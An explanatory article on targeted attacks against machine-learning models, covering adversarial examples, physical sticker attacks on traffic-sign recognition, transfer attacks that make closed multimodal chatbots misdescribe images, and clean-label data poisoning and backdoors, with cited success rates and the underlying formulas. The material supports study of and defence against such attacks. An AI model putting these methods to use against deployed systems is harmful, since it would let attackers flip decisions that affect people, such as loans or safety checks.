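# Targeted attacks on trained models: single predictions and high-risk events

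## What does it mean to attack one prediction or one kind of event?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine-learning systems and defences against them. Early research often considered attackers who wanted to disrupt a whole system, for example by feeding a spam filter so much misleading mail that its owner would switch it off. A targeted attack leaves the system working for almost everyone but makes it fail on one chosen input, on one group of inputs, or in one rare and damaging way. People who run a model tend to judge it by its average performance, which a targeted attack may barely change.

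### A loan model and one applicant

Suppose a bank wants to predict which applicants will repay a loan. It gathers records of 100,000 past loans as training data. Each record contains the facts from the application form (income, debts, years in the current job) and a label, which is 1 if the borrower repaid and 0 if the borrower defaulted. The model is a formula that turns the facts on a form into a score between 0 and 1. The formula contains many numbers, called weights, and training adjusts them to make the scores fit the labels.

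A loss function makes "fit" exact by attaching a penalty to each score according to its distance from the label. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, give the squared error as a common choice. Under that rule a score of 0.8 for a borrower who repaid costs (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, while the same score for a borrower who defaulted costs 0.64. Training selects the weights with the smallest total penalty:

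$$w^* = \arg\min_w \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_w(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th form, $y_i$ is its label, $f_w(x_i)$ is the score that the weights $w$ produce, and $\ell$ is the loss. Every record contributes a term to the sum, so every record can affect the final weights and, through them, the scores of people who aren't in the data. An attacker who tampers with training data relies on this influence.

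The bank keeps another 10,000 past loans out of training and uses them as test inputs. If it approves every loan that scores above 0.5 and its decisions are right for 9,200 of the 10,000, the model's accuracy is 92%. That figure is a guide to accuracy on next year's applicants only if they resemble last year's, an assumption that Barreno and colleagues call stationarity.

An applicant named Dana sends in a form. The model scores it at 0.3, and the bank correctly refuses her, since she would default. An attacker, perhaps Dana herself, wants the bank to approve the loan. Her form is the target input. If the attack works, the bank's measured accuracy can stay at 92%, because Dana is not among the 10,000 test cases. Even if she were, accuracy would only drop to 91.99%.

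### What the attacker wants to break

Security engineers distinguish attacks on availability, which make a system unusable, from attacks on integrity, which make a running system produce the attacker's answer. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) applies this distinction to machine learning. The report, numbered AI 100-2, is the standard taxonomy of the field from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It also has a category for attacks on privacy, such as recovering training records from a model, which are a separate subject.

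An availability attack on the loan model would reduce its accuracy for all applicants. An early attack on a spam filter added long runs of ordinary words to spam messages that the filter would train on, which led it to block legitimate mail. Damage on that scale is usually easy to notice because, as Vassilev and colleagues point out, anyone who monitors the standard performance figures will see them fall.

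Integrity attacks differ in how many inputs they affect. The narrowest attack changes the model's answer for Dana and, as far as possible, for nobody else. A subpopulation attack covers a whole group, such as all self-employed applicants under thirty in one town. If that group makes up 1% of applicants and the model becomes wrong about every one of them, overall accuracy falls from 92% to about 91%, which a bank could easily attribute to a bad quarter. A backdoor is a hidden rule in the model that produces the attacker's chosen behaviour when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. It has no fixed list of victims, because any form with the trigger gets the attacker's answer, while other forms get the usual one.

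The word "targeted" has two meanings in this literature. Barreno and colleagues call an attack targeted if the attacker cares about one particular point or a small set of points. In work on altered inputs, "targeted" usually means that the attacker picks which wrong class the model should output, and "untargeted" means that any mistake will do. This second distinction disappears when there are only two answers, such as approve and refuse, but with a thousand image classes it makes a large difference to how hard the attack is.

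A loan model is a convenient example, but experiments don't typically use one. Vassilev and colleagues cite attacks on financial and medical tables, including evasion of financial models. But the methods they survey for flipping a single prediction with correctly labelled training data had been tried only on images, with one exception. Subpopulation attacks have been tried on a wider range of data, including text and tables.

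### Three places to act

An attacker can change the input, the training data or the weights. Evasion means changing the input at the time of use. The result is an adversarial example, an input altered slightly and deliberately so that the model gets it wrong. Data poisoning means adding or altering training records. It is targeted when the attacker wants to change the model's answer on a particular input without altering that input. An attacker with access to the trained weights can edit them directly.

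| Where the attacker acts | What the attacker needs | What changes | What stays as it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Control over Dana's form, plus some knowledge of how the model responds | The form that the model scores | Training data and weights |
| Training data | A way to add or alter past loan records before training | The weights, by way of training | Dana's form |
| Weights | Write access to the finished model, or a role in supplying it | The weights, directly | Training data and Dana's form |

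These correspond to what Vassilev and colleagues call control of testing data, of training data and of the model. Their list of attacker capabilities has three more entries. One is control of the source code, which matters when a bank hands training over to a contractor or uses someone else's software library. Another is query access, the ability to submit inputs and read the outputs. The last is a restriction, since in many settings the attacker can supply records but cannot choose their labels. For example, a fraudster can take out a loan, but the bank records whether it was repaid. Attacks that respect this limit use clean-label poisons, training examples whose labels look correct to a human.

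Backdoors belong in more than one row of the table. Usually the attacker plants the rule by poisoning the training data, and later has to control an input to present the trigger. An attacker with access to the weights or the training code can plant the rule without poisoning the data, but someone still has to present the trigger.

### What the attacker knows, spends and achieves

Two attackers with the same access may know very different things about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker can see the model's internals and, under the strictest definition, its training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees at most the answers to queries. Gray-box attacks fall in between; for example, the attacker may know the model's design but not its weights. White-box attacks are often unrealistic, but researchers study them because a defence that withstands them should also withstand weaker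 attackers. Keeping a model secret also offers limited protection, because an attacker can often build a surrogate, a similar model whose internals they can inspect, develop the attack on it and then use that attack against the secret model.

The poison budget is the amount of training data the attacker controls. Researchers state it as a share of the training set or as a number of examples, and the two can give different impressions. For example, 100 false loan records are 1% of a training set of 10,000 records but 0.01% of a set of a million. A reader comparing two attacks needs to know which figure stayed fixed as the training set grew.

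In *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) ask how much an attacker can achieve by altering a small share of the training data, treating the problem as a game. A training set and one target example are drawn at random from the same source. The attacker sees both and alters up to a share $\eta$ of the training set. The learner trains on the altered set and then predicts the target. This breaks standard learning theory's assumption that the training data and the test case are independent, because the attacker alters the training set after seeing the target.

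The simplest version of the game has a single type of applicant. Suppose a bank has records of 10,000 past borrowers with identical forms, each as likely to repay as to default, and predicts that the next such borrower will do what most of them did. Nobody can predict that borrower better than a coin toss, so the error rate is 50% before any attack. The number who repaid will usually fall within 100 of 5,000, since 100 is two standard deviations. An attacker who knows how the next borrower will turn out, and who may alter 100 records (a budget of 1%), can therefore nearly always change the majority to the wrong outcome, which raises the error rate to about 98%.

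The weakness comes from the sharp cut-off, and majority voting is not the only method that has it. Earlier work by Hanneke and colleagues showed that when the data are noisy, an attacker can use this approach to make any learner without randomness almost certain to err. A learner that picks its answer partly at random does better, because a small change in the counts then changes only the odds of each answer. Chornomaz and colleagues proved that the lowest achievable extra error, compared with the best available rule on clean data, grows roughly as $\sqrt{d\eta}$, where $d$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class of models is, and $\eta$ is the fraction of the data the attacker can corrupt. For $d = 1$ and $\eta = 0.01$, the square root is 0.1, so the extra error is of the order of ten percentage points. These are worst-case results, in which the attacker also chooses the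 source of the data, so they do not predict what would happen to a particular bank. They do show that corrupting 1% of the data can add more than about one percentage point of error.

Experimenters report the outcome as an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wanted. One attempt on a single target proves little, so they repeat the attack on many targets, often retraining the model each time. For a backdoor, each attempt is usually an input with the trigger added. The success rate means little without the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs, because a bank's model that approved every applicant would give the attacker a perfect score, but the bank would quickly stop using it.

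### From one input to one kind of event

Sometimes the attacker has no particular applicant in mind and wants a certain kind of disaster to happen more often. Call the disaster $E$ and let $p$ be its probability in a single ordinary use of the system. $E$ is a high-risk event if $p$ is very small and the harm when it happens is very large. For the bank, $E$ might be approving a ten-million-dollar loan to a company that does not exist. If an AI agent has access to the bank's accounts, $E$ might be a payment to a stranger.

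Vassilev and colleagues define risk by both the threat of an event and the severity of its outcome, and a simple calculation shows why both matter. If $p$ is one in a million and $E$ costs $10 million, the expected loss is $10 per application. An attacker who raises $p$ to one in ten thousand raises the expected loss to $1,000. Accuracy falls by about a hundredth of a percentage point, the same amount as if Dana alone had been in the test set.

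The phrase "ordinary use" matters in this definition because a backdoor can leave $p$ unchanged for ordinary applicants, who never present the trigger, and still make $E$ close to certain when the trigger appears. How often $E$ then happens depends on how often somebody submits the trigger, which the attacker may control. The value of $p$ therefore depends on both the model and the people who use it.

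### How the vocabulary settled

Most of these distinctions go back to Barreno and colleagues, who used a network intrusion detector as their example. They sorted attacks along three axes. The first separates causative attacks, which influence the training data, from exploratory attacks, which probe the learner for mistakes without affecting training. The second runs from targeted to indiscriminate attacks, which they described as a continuous spectrum. The third separates attacks on integrity from attacks on availability. In their table, the purpose of a causative, targeted attack on integrity is to "Permit a specific intrusion", which is the equivalent of Dana's case in network security. Editing a trained model's weights directly doesn't clearly fit the scheme, because it changes the model without touching the training data.

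NIST began standardising the terms with a draft by Tabassi, Burns and colleagues (2019), *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning*. A new draft, numbered AI 100-2, replaced it in March 2023. NIST says it published those guidelines in January 2024 and later finalised a revised edition, dated March 2025, with an index of attacks. That edition, by Vassilev and colleagues, treats control of the model as a separate capability. For generative systems, it also adds misuse to the list of attacker goals, meaning attacks that get around a developer's restrictions. On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) released a further draft under the same title, mainly about attacks on agents, and invited comments until 18 December.

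Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025) object in *Securing AI Systems*, a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, that NIST sorts attacks by type of system and by the attacker's goal, so one technique appears under several headings. Model poisoning, NIST's term for tampering with the model itself, has three identifiers. The guide instead lists eleven attacks by technique, with a single entry for data poisoning that covers five of NIST's classes. That is simpler for an engineer who wants to know what to protect, but it puts an attack that ruins a model for everyone under the same heading as one that changes the answer for Dana. The bank would notice only the first attack in its accuracy figures.

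## How can a changed input produce a chosen wrong answer?

Dana can't reach the bank's training data or the model's weights, but she fills in the loan form, and an evasion attack needs no other access. Most of the research uses pictures instead of forms, because a picture contains many thousands of numbers and anyone can see at a glance whether an altered copy still looks the same.

### The attacker's search

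Let $x$ be the original input, $C(x)$ the label that the model gives it, and $t$ the label that the attacker wants. The attacker searches for a change $\delta$ that satisfies two conditions:

$$C(x+\delta) = t \quad \text{and} \quad \|\delta\| \le \epsilon$$

The second condition limits the size of the change to $\epsilon$. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" and posed nearly the same problem, but they fixed the label and looked for the smallest change that would produce it.

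The search works like training, except that the attacker holds the weights fixed and adjusts the input in small steps to lower the loss on the wrong label $t$. With white-box access, the attacker can calculate which way to change each pixel value.

Szegedy and colleagues altered randomly selected photographs so that AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled every one "ostrich". The average change was about 0.0065 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. This is less than two of the 255 steps between black and white in an ordinary digital image.

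*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes three ways to measure the size of a change to an image: the number of altered pixels, the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, and the largest change to any single colour value. None of them matches human perception perfectly. The 2026 studies described below use the third measure with a limit of 16/255, so every colour value in the image may change by up to 16 of the 255 steps, or about 6% of the full range.

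Causing a chosen error is harder than causing any error. A classifier with a thousand classes has 999 wrong labels for each picture, and an attacker who only wants a mistake can use whichever is easiest to produce. To get one particular label, the attacker has to raise its score above every other label's, including other wrong labels whose scores the same change may also raise. Some labels are much harder to produce from a given picture than others, so Carlini and Wagner report results for the easiest target, the hardest target and one picked at random.

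### Why many tiny changes add up

A linear model is enough to show the effect. It multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose a lender's model has 1,000 features, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and every weight is +0.1 or −0.1. The output is "approve" if the total is above zero and "refuse" otherwise. One applicant's total is −1, so the output is "refuse".

The attacker now shifts every feature by 0.02, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. Each shift adds 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002 to the total, and there are a thousand of them:

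$$1{,}000 \times 0.1 \times 0.02 = 2$$

The total rises from −1 to +1 and the model approves the loan, although no feature changed by more than 2% of its range.

Random errors of the same size would have almost no effect. If each shift were equally likely to go up or down, most of the contributions would cancel out, and the total would typically move by about 0.002 × √1,000, or 0.06. The combined effect of planned shifts grows in proportion to the number of features, while that of random shifts grows only with its square root. A model can therefore handle noisy data well and still be easy to attack.

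The attack's effect depends heavily on the number of features. With ten features and the same weights, the planned shifts would add only 0.02 to the total. An ordinary loan form has too few values for this kind of attack to have much effect, whereas a small colour photograph, 224 pixels on each side, contains 150,528.

This argument comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They tested it on a linear model that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on ordinary digits and 99% after they shifted each pixel by 0.25, a quarter of the range, in the worst direction. People can still read the shifted digits easily because nearly every pixel in the original images is either ink or blank paper. The same method also worked on GoogLeNet, a deep network for photographs, where a shift of about 0.007 per value, the smallest step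 that an 8-bit image can record, changed the model's answer.

Szegedy and colleagues had suspected nonlinearity instead. They described adversarial examples as rare "pockets" that a highly nonlinear network creates in the space of possible images and that random sampling almost never hits. Their own measurements fit the linear account at least as well. To get every training image misclassified, they needed an average distortion of 0.062 for a simple linear classifier of digits and 0.058 for a network with two hidden layers. If deep nonlinearity were the cause, the linear classifier should have been much harder to fool.

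The linear account has problems too. A deep network is made of many linear pieces joined at bends. If the linear account were strictly true, an image and its adversarial version would lie on the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they do not, and that there are more bends in the adversarial direction away from an image than in a random one. This rules out the strict version of the theory. A looser version may still be true, since a function can bend often and still increase steadily, in which case the small contributions would still add up. Theorists have not settled the matter. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) cites five earlier attempts at an explanation before presenting its own analysis of the networks commonly used for images.

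### Why a failed attack proves little

If a search finds no adversarial example, either none exists within the limit or the search was too weak. Defensive distillation, an early defence, shows how easily people can confuse the two. It trains a second network to imitate the softened outputs of a first, and it cut the success rate of the attacks known at the time from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then designed stronger attacks that succeeded against the defence on 100% of the images they tried. In one extreme case, they changed a large image classifier's answer by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, which nobody could see.

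Adversarial training can make a model harder to fool by adding attacked images, with their correct labels, to the training data. Goodfellow and colleagues used it on a digit classifier and cut its error rate under their own fast attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. The classifier was still highly confident in its remaining mistakes. Such a test also covers only the attacks that someone has thought to try. Showing that no change within a given limit can fool a model requires a proof, which randomized smoothing (averaging the model's answers over noisy copies of the input) can supply.

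### Stickers, turtles and real cars

In the attacks described so far, the attacker feeds the altered numbers directly to the model. An attacker in the street has to alter an object that a camera will photograph. The distance, angle and light vary, printers get colours slightly wrong, and the camera may not register very small changes.

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, searched for a surface pattern that produces the attacker's label on average over a range of simulated views. They then 3D-printed a turtle designed to be classified as a rifle and a baseball designed to be classified as an espresso, and took 100 photographs of each.

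| Object and chosen label | Chosen label | Some other wrong label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle, "rifle" | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball, "espresso" | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The classifier had recognised unaltered prints of both objects every time. The baseball results again show that a chosen answer is harder to get than a wrong one. The model was wrong in 90% of the photographs but gave the attacker's answer in only 59%. Athalye and colleagues' search balanced success against visible colour difference, with no hard limit on the change. Solid objects needed larger changes than flat pictures.

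Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. The stickers are easy to see but look like graffiti, which drivers are used to ignoring. The change had to stay on the sign but had no numerical limit. The target classifier gave the chosen wrong label, a 45 mph speed limit, in 100% of the laboratory images and 84.8% of the video frames from a moving car. The conditions favoured the attacker because Eykholt and colleagues had built the classifier themselves and had full access to it.

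A classifier of this kind receives a picture already cropped to the sign, but a car also needs a detector to find the sign in a full street scene. Critics replied within months with *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), and Eykholt and colleagues extended their method to a detector. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) reviewed the exchange and warned that attacks that work on digital images often fail on physical ones. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) then reported that altered speed-limit signs had consistently fooled a commercial car in real driving.

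The broadest test on commercial cars came later, in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), which tried published sticker attacks on four car models from best-selling brands. The attacks were designed to make the car miss a sign altogether, rather than make it read 45 mph. Of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, two worked every time and 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with the average of 51.6% reported in the original papers.

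Part of the reason seems to be that once these cars recognise a sign, they keep it in memory until they have driven past. A sticker meant to hide the sign therefore has to work at every moment when the car might recognise it. If there are 20 such moments and the sticker works at each with a probability of 90%, independently of the others, it hides the sign for the whole approach only 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). Wang and colleagues found that some attacks with reported success rates of roughly 50% to 90% succeeded at most 6.6% of the time once this memory was taken into account, even with full access to the model. The same memory helps an attacker who puts up a fake sign, because the car only has to recognise it as real once.

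### Transfer to closed models

Carmakers and AI companies usually keep their models closed, so an attacker has to build the adversarial example on a surrogate model and hope it transfers, meaning it also works on the closed model.

Szegedy and colleagues noticed early on that adversarial examples made for one network can also cause errors in another. Adversarial digits made for one network caused a 20.3% error rate on a smaller network that had made no mistakes on the original digits. Larger random noise caused no errors on the smaller network. The examples also transferred between networks that shared no training data. Goodfellow and colleagues explain this with the linear account. Two models that learn the same task tend to end up with similar weights, so shifts that line up with one model's weights will largely line up with the other's.

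Current attacks target multimodal language models, chatbots that accept pictures as well as text. In these models, a vision encoder turns the picture into a list of numbers representing its content, and the language model writes its answer from that list. Several good vision encoders are public, so an attacker can slightly alter a source picture until those encoders give it nearly the same numbers as a chosen target picture. If a closed model's encoder works similarly, the chatbot will describe the target picture, while a person still sees the source.

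A chatbot answers in free text instead of choosing from a fixed list of labels. This makes a chosen outcome harder to bring about than with a classifier, as Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment*. It also makes success harder to define. The usual solution is to have the chatbot describe both the altered picture and the target picture, then ask another language model to rate the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1.

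*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test, run in August 2026 with 1,000 pairs of pictures and the 16/255 limit. A similarity of at least 0.5 counted as a success. The paper's attack succeeded on 55.7% of the pairs with GPT-5.6 Luna, 59.6% with GPT-5.6 Terra, 61.4% with GPT-5.6 Sol, 75.6% with Claude Opus 5 and 81.2% with Gemini 3.7 Flash. It averaged 66.7% across these models, compared with 45.2% for the best earlier method.

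Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) presented that earlier method in *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models* and tested it on older chatbots with both kinds of goal. On average across four closed models, it produced the chosen content 63.4% of the time and some wrong description 90.6% of the time. The gap was wider for Claude 3.5, at 8.2% against 66.7%.

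The two sets of results also show that vulnerability changes unevenly from one model generation to the next. Li and colleagues' method reached 88.0% on GPT-5, but only 25% to 32% when Jia and colleagues ran it on the three GPT-5.6 models. With Anthropic's models, the figure rose from 8.2% on Claude 3.5 to 68.3% on Claude Opus 5. The studies used different test pictures, so the exact differences mean little, but the results give no reason to assume that newer models are safer.

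### How much depends on the scoring rule

A similarity of 0.5 is a loose standard. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Yuan, Mao and colleagues, May 2026) also used 1,000 pairs and a limit of 16/255, and reported results at four thresholds. The table gives the range across six closed models in their standard mode, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The middle column shows how the judge's instructions define scores just above each threshold.

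| Similarity required | What a score just above it means | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Related, but not highly similar | 72.3% to 94.2% |
| 0.5 | Same subject, with details missing or a different perspective | 44.5% to 76.8% |
| 0.7 | Same subject and same core meaning | 26.8% to 58.5% |
| 0.9 | Close to identical in meaning | 3.3% to 12.1% |

The same pictures and answers can therefore support a reported success rate of 77% or 12% for a single model, depending on the similarity threshold, and neither figure is wrong. The 0.5 threshold does detect a real effect, since four older and weaker attacks reached it on these models only 0% or 1% of the time. The 0.9 threshold is probably too strict for most purposes, because even two honest descriptions of the same photograph can score below it. Yuan and colleagues also checked the answers without a similarity score, by looking for up to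 three key nouns from the description of the target picture. At least one noun appeared in 73% to 92% of the answers from three closed models, but all of them appeared in only 20% to 28%.

Jia and colleagues' 66.7% probably also includes many loose matches. The average similarity over all their pairs was 0.54, and no score can be below zero, so the successful two-thirds averaged at most about 0.81. An attacker has good odds of making a chatbot report a dog in a picture of a car, but not of making it describe a particular scene in detail.

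Success also depends heavily on the size of the change. In a smaller test on 100 pairs and three closed models, Yuan and colleagues' attack succeeded 4% of the time with a limit of 4/255, 28.3% with 8/255, 60% with 16/255 and 80% with 32/255. They consider 32/255 well above what people usually accept as imperceptible. A reported success rate is therefore incomplete without this limit.

Turning on a model's step-by-step reasoning changed the success rates by less than three percentage points, which suggests that the error arises when the encoder processes the picture and that later reasoning can't correct it. Blurring the picture slightly before the model received it helped much more, reducing the success rates to 3% on GPT-5.4, 22% on Gemini 3 Flash and 29% on Claude Opus 4.6. But the attack wasn't designed to overcome blurring, and one that was might succeed more often. Defensive distillation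 also looked strong until someone designed an attack against it.

All these rates come from one task, describing a photograph. Yuan and colleagues leave open whether their attack would work when a user asks specific questions or holds a longer conversation, and they say it isn't designed for screenshots full of text. A bank that uses a chatbot to read scanned loan documents therefore can't tell from these rates whether its own risk is high or low. The rates are also based on one attempt per pair, and repeated attempts would give an attacker a better chance.

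### Do real attackers need small changes?

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) object to an assumption common in papers on defences, that the attacker receives a random picture and may alter it only slightly. They could not connect this assumption to any specific security problem. They ask researchers to start with a real system and someone who has a reason to attack it, then work out what that person could do.

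One of their examples is a man who streams a pay-per-view boxing match illegally and wants to evade software that recognises copyrighted video. He can crop the picture, add a wide border or film a television screen. His viewers will notice but won't mind, so the change doesn't need to be invisible. In other cases the attacker can make up an input from scratch, as long as it doesn't look suspicious, because nobody sees an original to compare it with. Dana is in a similar position. The bank has no honest copy of her form to compare with the one she sends, so she could simply overstate her income.

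Text fits the small-change model even less well than video. A word can't be changed by 0.02, so researchers limit the number of words an attacker may change, or require that the text still serve its purpose. A spam message, for example, must still advertise its product. Gilmer and colleagues exempt some spam research from their criticism because it gave realistic reasons for its limits. They also cite Barreno and colleagues' distinction between a spammer who wants to get any message past the filter and one who needs a particular message to arrive. The second spammer has the harder task, for much the same reason that a chosen label is harder to reach than any wrong one.

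The evidence from cars mostly supports the objection. Attacks that worked well on researchers' own models usually failed on commercial ones, and a vandal who wants drivers to miss a stop sign can take it down without attacking a model at all.

Gilmer and colleagues accept that studying small changes can still be worthwhile for reasons unrelated to security, such as learning how machine perception differs from human perception. Some physical attacks also meet their demand for realism. The stickers on the stop sign were plainly visible, but they were plausible because they looked like ordinary graffiti.

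A strict limit is most justified when a person and a model look at the same picture and the person would step in if something seemed wrong. This was uncommon in 2018 but is more common now that companies let chatbots read images and act on them while an employee glances at the same screen. If the employee sees a damaged house and the model describes a sound one, the employee's check has failed without anyone noticing. Yuan and colleagues conclude from their results that a model that interprets images should not be the only check before a safety-critical decision.

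## How can tampered training data flip one chosen prediction?

Dana may be unable to change her form, for example because the bank gets her income from her employer and her debts from a credit agency. If she can get records into the training data, she can still try targeted poisoning, which requires no change to the form and no trigger.

The crudest attack adds a copy of Dana's form to the training data with the label "repaid". A flexible model will learn that record along with the others and approve her. But the attacker often can't control labels, and anyone who checks the records could spot the false one. Most research therefore uses clean-label poisons, which are altered examples with correct labels. For instance, an attacker might slightly change the pixel values in a picture of a frog that is labeled "frog".

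### A problem inside a problem

Let $D_c$ be the clean training data, $D_p$ the poison, $x_t$ the target input and $y_p$ the wrong label that the attacker wants. The attacker's problem is then:

$$\min_{D_p}\ \ell\big(f_{w^*}(x_t),\, y_p\big) \quad \text{where} \quad w^* = \arg\min_{w} \sum_{(x,y)\,\in\, D_c \cup D_p} \ell\big(f_w(x),\, y\big)$$

The part on the right is ordinary training, which the bank carries out, and the part on the left is the attacker's choice of poison. The poison affects the loss on the target only through the weights $w^*$ that training produces, so a poisoner has to predict how the weights will respond, while an attacker who alters an input works with fixed weights.

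Researchers have solved this problem directly for simple models. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier solutions for support vector machines and for logistic regression, a common method in credit scoring. An exact solution for a deep network would take far too much computation, because it would have to trace the effect of every poisoned pixel through every step of training.

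Trial and error is no better. Most of the experiments below use CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. A poison budget of 1% is 500 training photographs. Each contains 3,072 colour values, so the attacker has about 1.5 million numbers to choose. If one training run took an hour, testing a small change to each number once would take 175 years. Training also starts from random weights and processes the data in random order, so the attacker can't know exactly which weights the victim will end up with.

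### Six points on a line

The attack is easy to see in a nearest-neighbour classifier, which trains only by storing the data. It gives each new input the label of the closest stored point. Suppose class A has points at 1, 2 and 3, class B has points at 7, 8 and 9, and the target is at 4. The closest point is the A at 3, so the classifier labels the target A.

The attacker adds one B point at 4.2, only 0.2 away from the target, so the target's predicted label changes to B. The classifier still labels all six original points correctly, even if it labels each one using only the other points. The A at 3 is the closest to being mislabelled, but it is 1 away from the A at 2 and 1.2 away from the added point. A test on these six points would therefore show 100% accuracy both before and after the attack.

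The poison also affects some other inputs. The border between the classes moves from 5, halfway between 3 and 7, to 3.6, halfway between 3 and 4.2, so every input between 3.6 and 5 changes from A to B. The loss of accuracy depends on how many real inputs fall in that range. An isolated target suits the attacker because there are few clean points nearby to keep the border from moving and few other inputs that would change along with the target.

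The attack also depends on the learning rule. If the classifier took a majority vote among the three nearest points, the A points at 3 and 2 would outvote the single poisoned point, and the attacker would need a second.

### Measuring the influence of one example

In a trained network, it is much harder to see which training examples a prediction depends on. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) estimated this with influence functions, a statistical tool from the 1970s. An influence function approximates how a result would change if one example counted slightly more or less, without repeating the whole calculation.

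An average is the simplest case. Suppose 100 past loans have an average size of $20,000, and one is for $120,000. The influence function estimates how much removing this loan would lower the average by dividing its distance from the average by the number of loans. This gives $100,000 / 100 = $1,000. The actual drop is $1,010.

For a trained model with $n$ training examples, the estimated change in the loss on a test input $z_t$ after removing the example $z$ is:

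$$\frac{1}{n}\, \nabla \ell(z_t)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(z)$$

The gradient $\nabla \ell(z)$ describes how training on the example $z$ shifts the weights, and $\nabla \ell(z_t)$ describes which weight changes affect the loss on the test input. The matrix $H$ measures how sharply the loss on the training data as a whole rises when the weights move in each direction. An example that the model fits poorly, and that shifts the weights in a direction where the loss on the other examples rises little, can therefore have a large effect on one prediction and little effect on the rest.

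Koh and Liang proposed influence functions mainly as a way to explain and debug models, but the same method can be used to alter a training image so that the loss on a chosen test image rises. They tested this on a network trained on 1,800 images to tell dogs from fish, which classified 591 of 600 test images correctly. An invisible change to a single training image flipped the prediction for 57% of those 591. Changing two training images flipped 77%, and changing ten flipped all but one.

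Altering one training image can also flip several predictions. Koh and Liang took 30 photographs of Koh's dog in various poses and altered one training image to raise the model's average loss on them. This flipped the model's predictions for 16 of them. The training image showed both a dog and a fish, and the model was less confident about it than about any other training example.

These results come from a setting that favours the attacker. Koh and Liang retrained only the last layer of a network already trained on other data, and they expected the attack to become harder as the training set grew.

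### Poisons that collide with the target

Anyone who saw the line would suspect the B point at 4.2, because it sits among the A's. With images, an attacker can hide this mismatch. A network's earlier layers turn the pixels into a list of features, and its last layer draws a border between the classes in the space of those features. A picture can therefore look like a B to a person while its features place it among the A's.

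In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) exploited this gap with an attack called feature collision. The poison looks like an ordinary picture from the attacker's chosen class, but its features almost match the target's. When the last layer learns to classify the poison according to its label, the decision boundary moves, and the target usually ends up in the same class as the poison.

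Shafahi and colleagues repeated Koh and Liang's task with 1,099 test images as targets, adding one poison and retraining the last layer each time. The attack succeeded on every target, with a median confidence of 99.6% in the wrong answer. Overall accuracy, originally 99.5%, fell by an average of 0.2%. They warn that this success rate is not typical. The last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights and only 1,801 training examples, so it could fit every example exactly, including the poison.

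A single poison failed when Shafahi and colleagues retrained all the layers. The earlier layers learned features that distinguished the poison from the target, and the poison moved back among the pictures of its own class. This is a weakness of feature collision, which relies on a flaw in the features that further training tends to correct. They partly overcame it by using 50 poisons made from varied pictures, each with some of the target's appearance blended in. The network could not easily separate all of them from the target, and the attack succeeded about 60% of the time when the target was a bird and the chosen label was "dog".

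Isolated targets were easier to attack, as the example on the line suggests. With 50 poisons, the attack changed the model's predictions for 70% of the airplanes it had classified correctly but with the least confidence, compared with 53% of randomly chosen targets.

### Imitating a mislabelled example

Many companies train a network from scratch, with no fixed features for a poison to collide with. Geiping and colleagues designed an attack for this case by looking at the way training uses its data. An example affects the weights only through its gradient, the direction in which it pushes them. If the attacker could insert the target with the wrong label, its gradient would push the weights towards the wrong answer. Poisons with correct labels can have the same effect if their gradients add up to a push in that direction:

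$$\nabla_w \ell\big(f_w(x_t),\, y_p\big) \approx \frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P} \nabla_w \ell\big(f_w(x_i+\delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $P$ is the number of poisons, $x_i$ is an ordinary training image, $\delta_i$ is the attacker's small change to it and $y_i$ is its correct label. Suppose a model has only two weights, and the mislabelled target would push them by 3 and 4. One poison pushes them by 2 and 1, another by 1 and 3. Neither push has the same direction as the target's, but their sum does. Someone inspecting the poisons one at a time may find nothing wrong with either.

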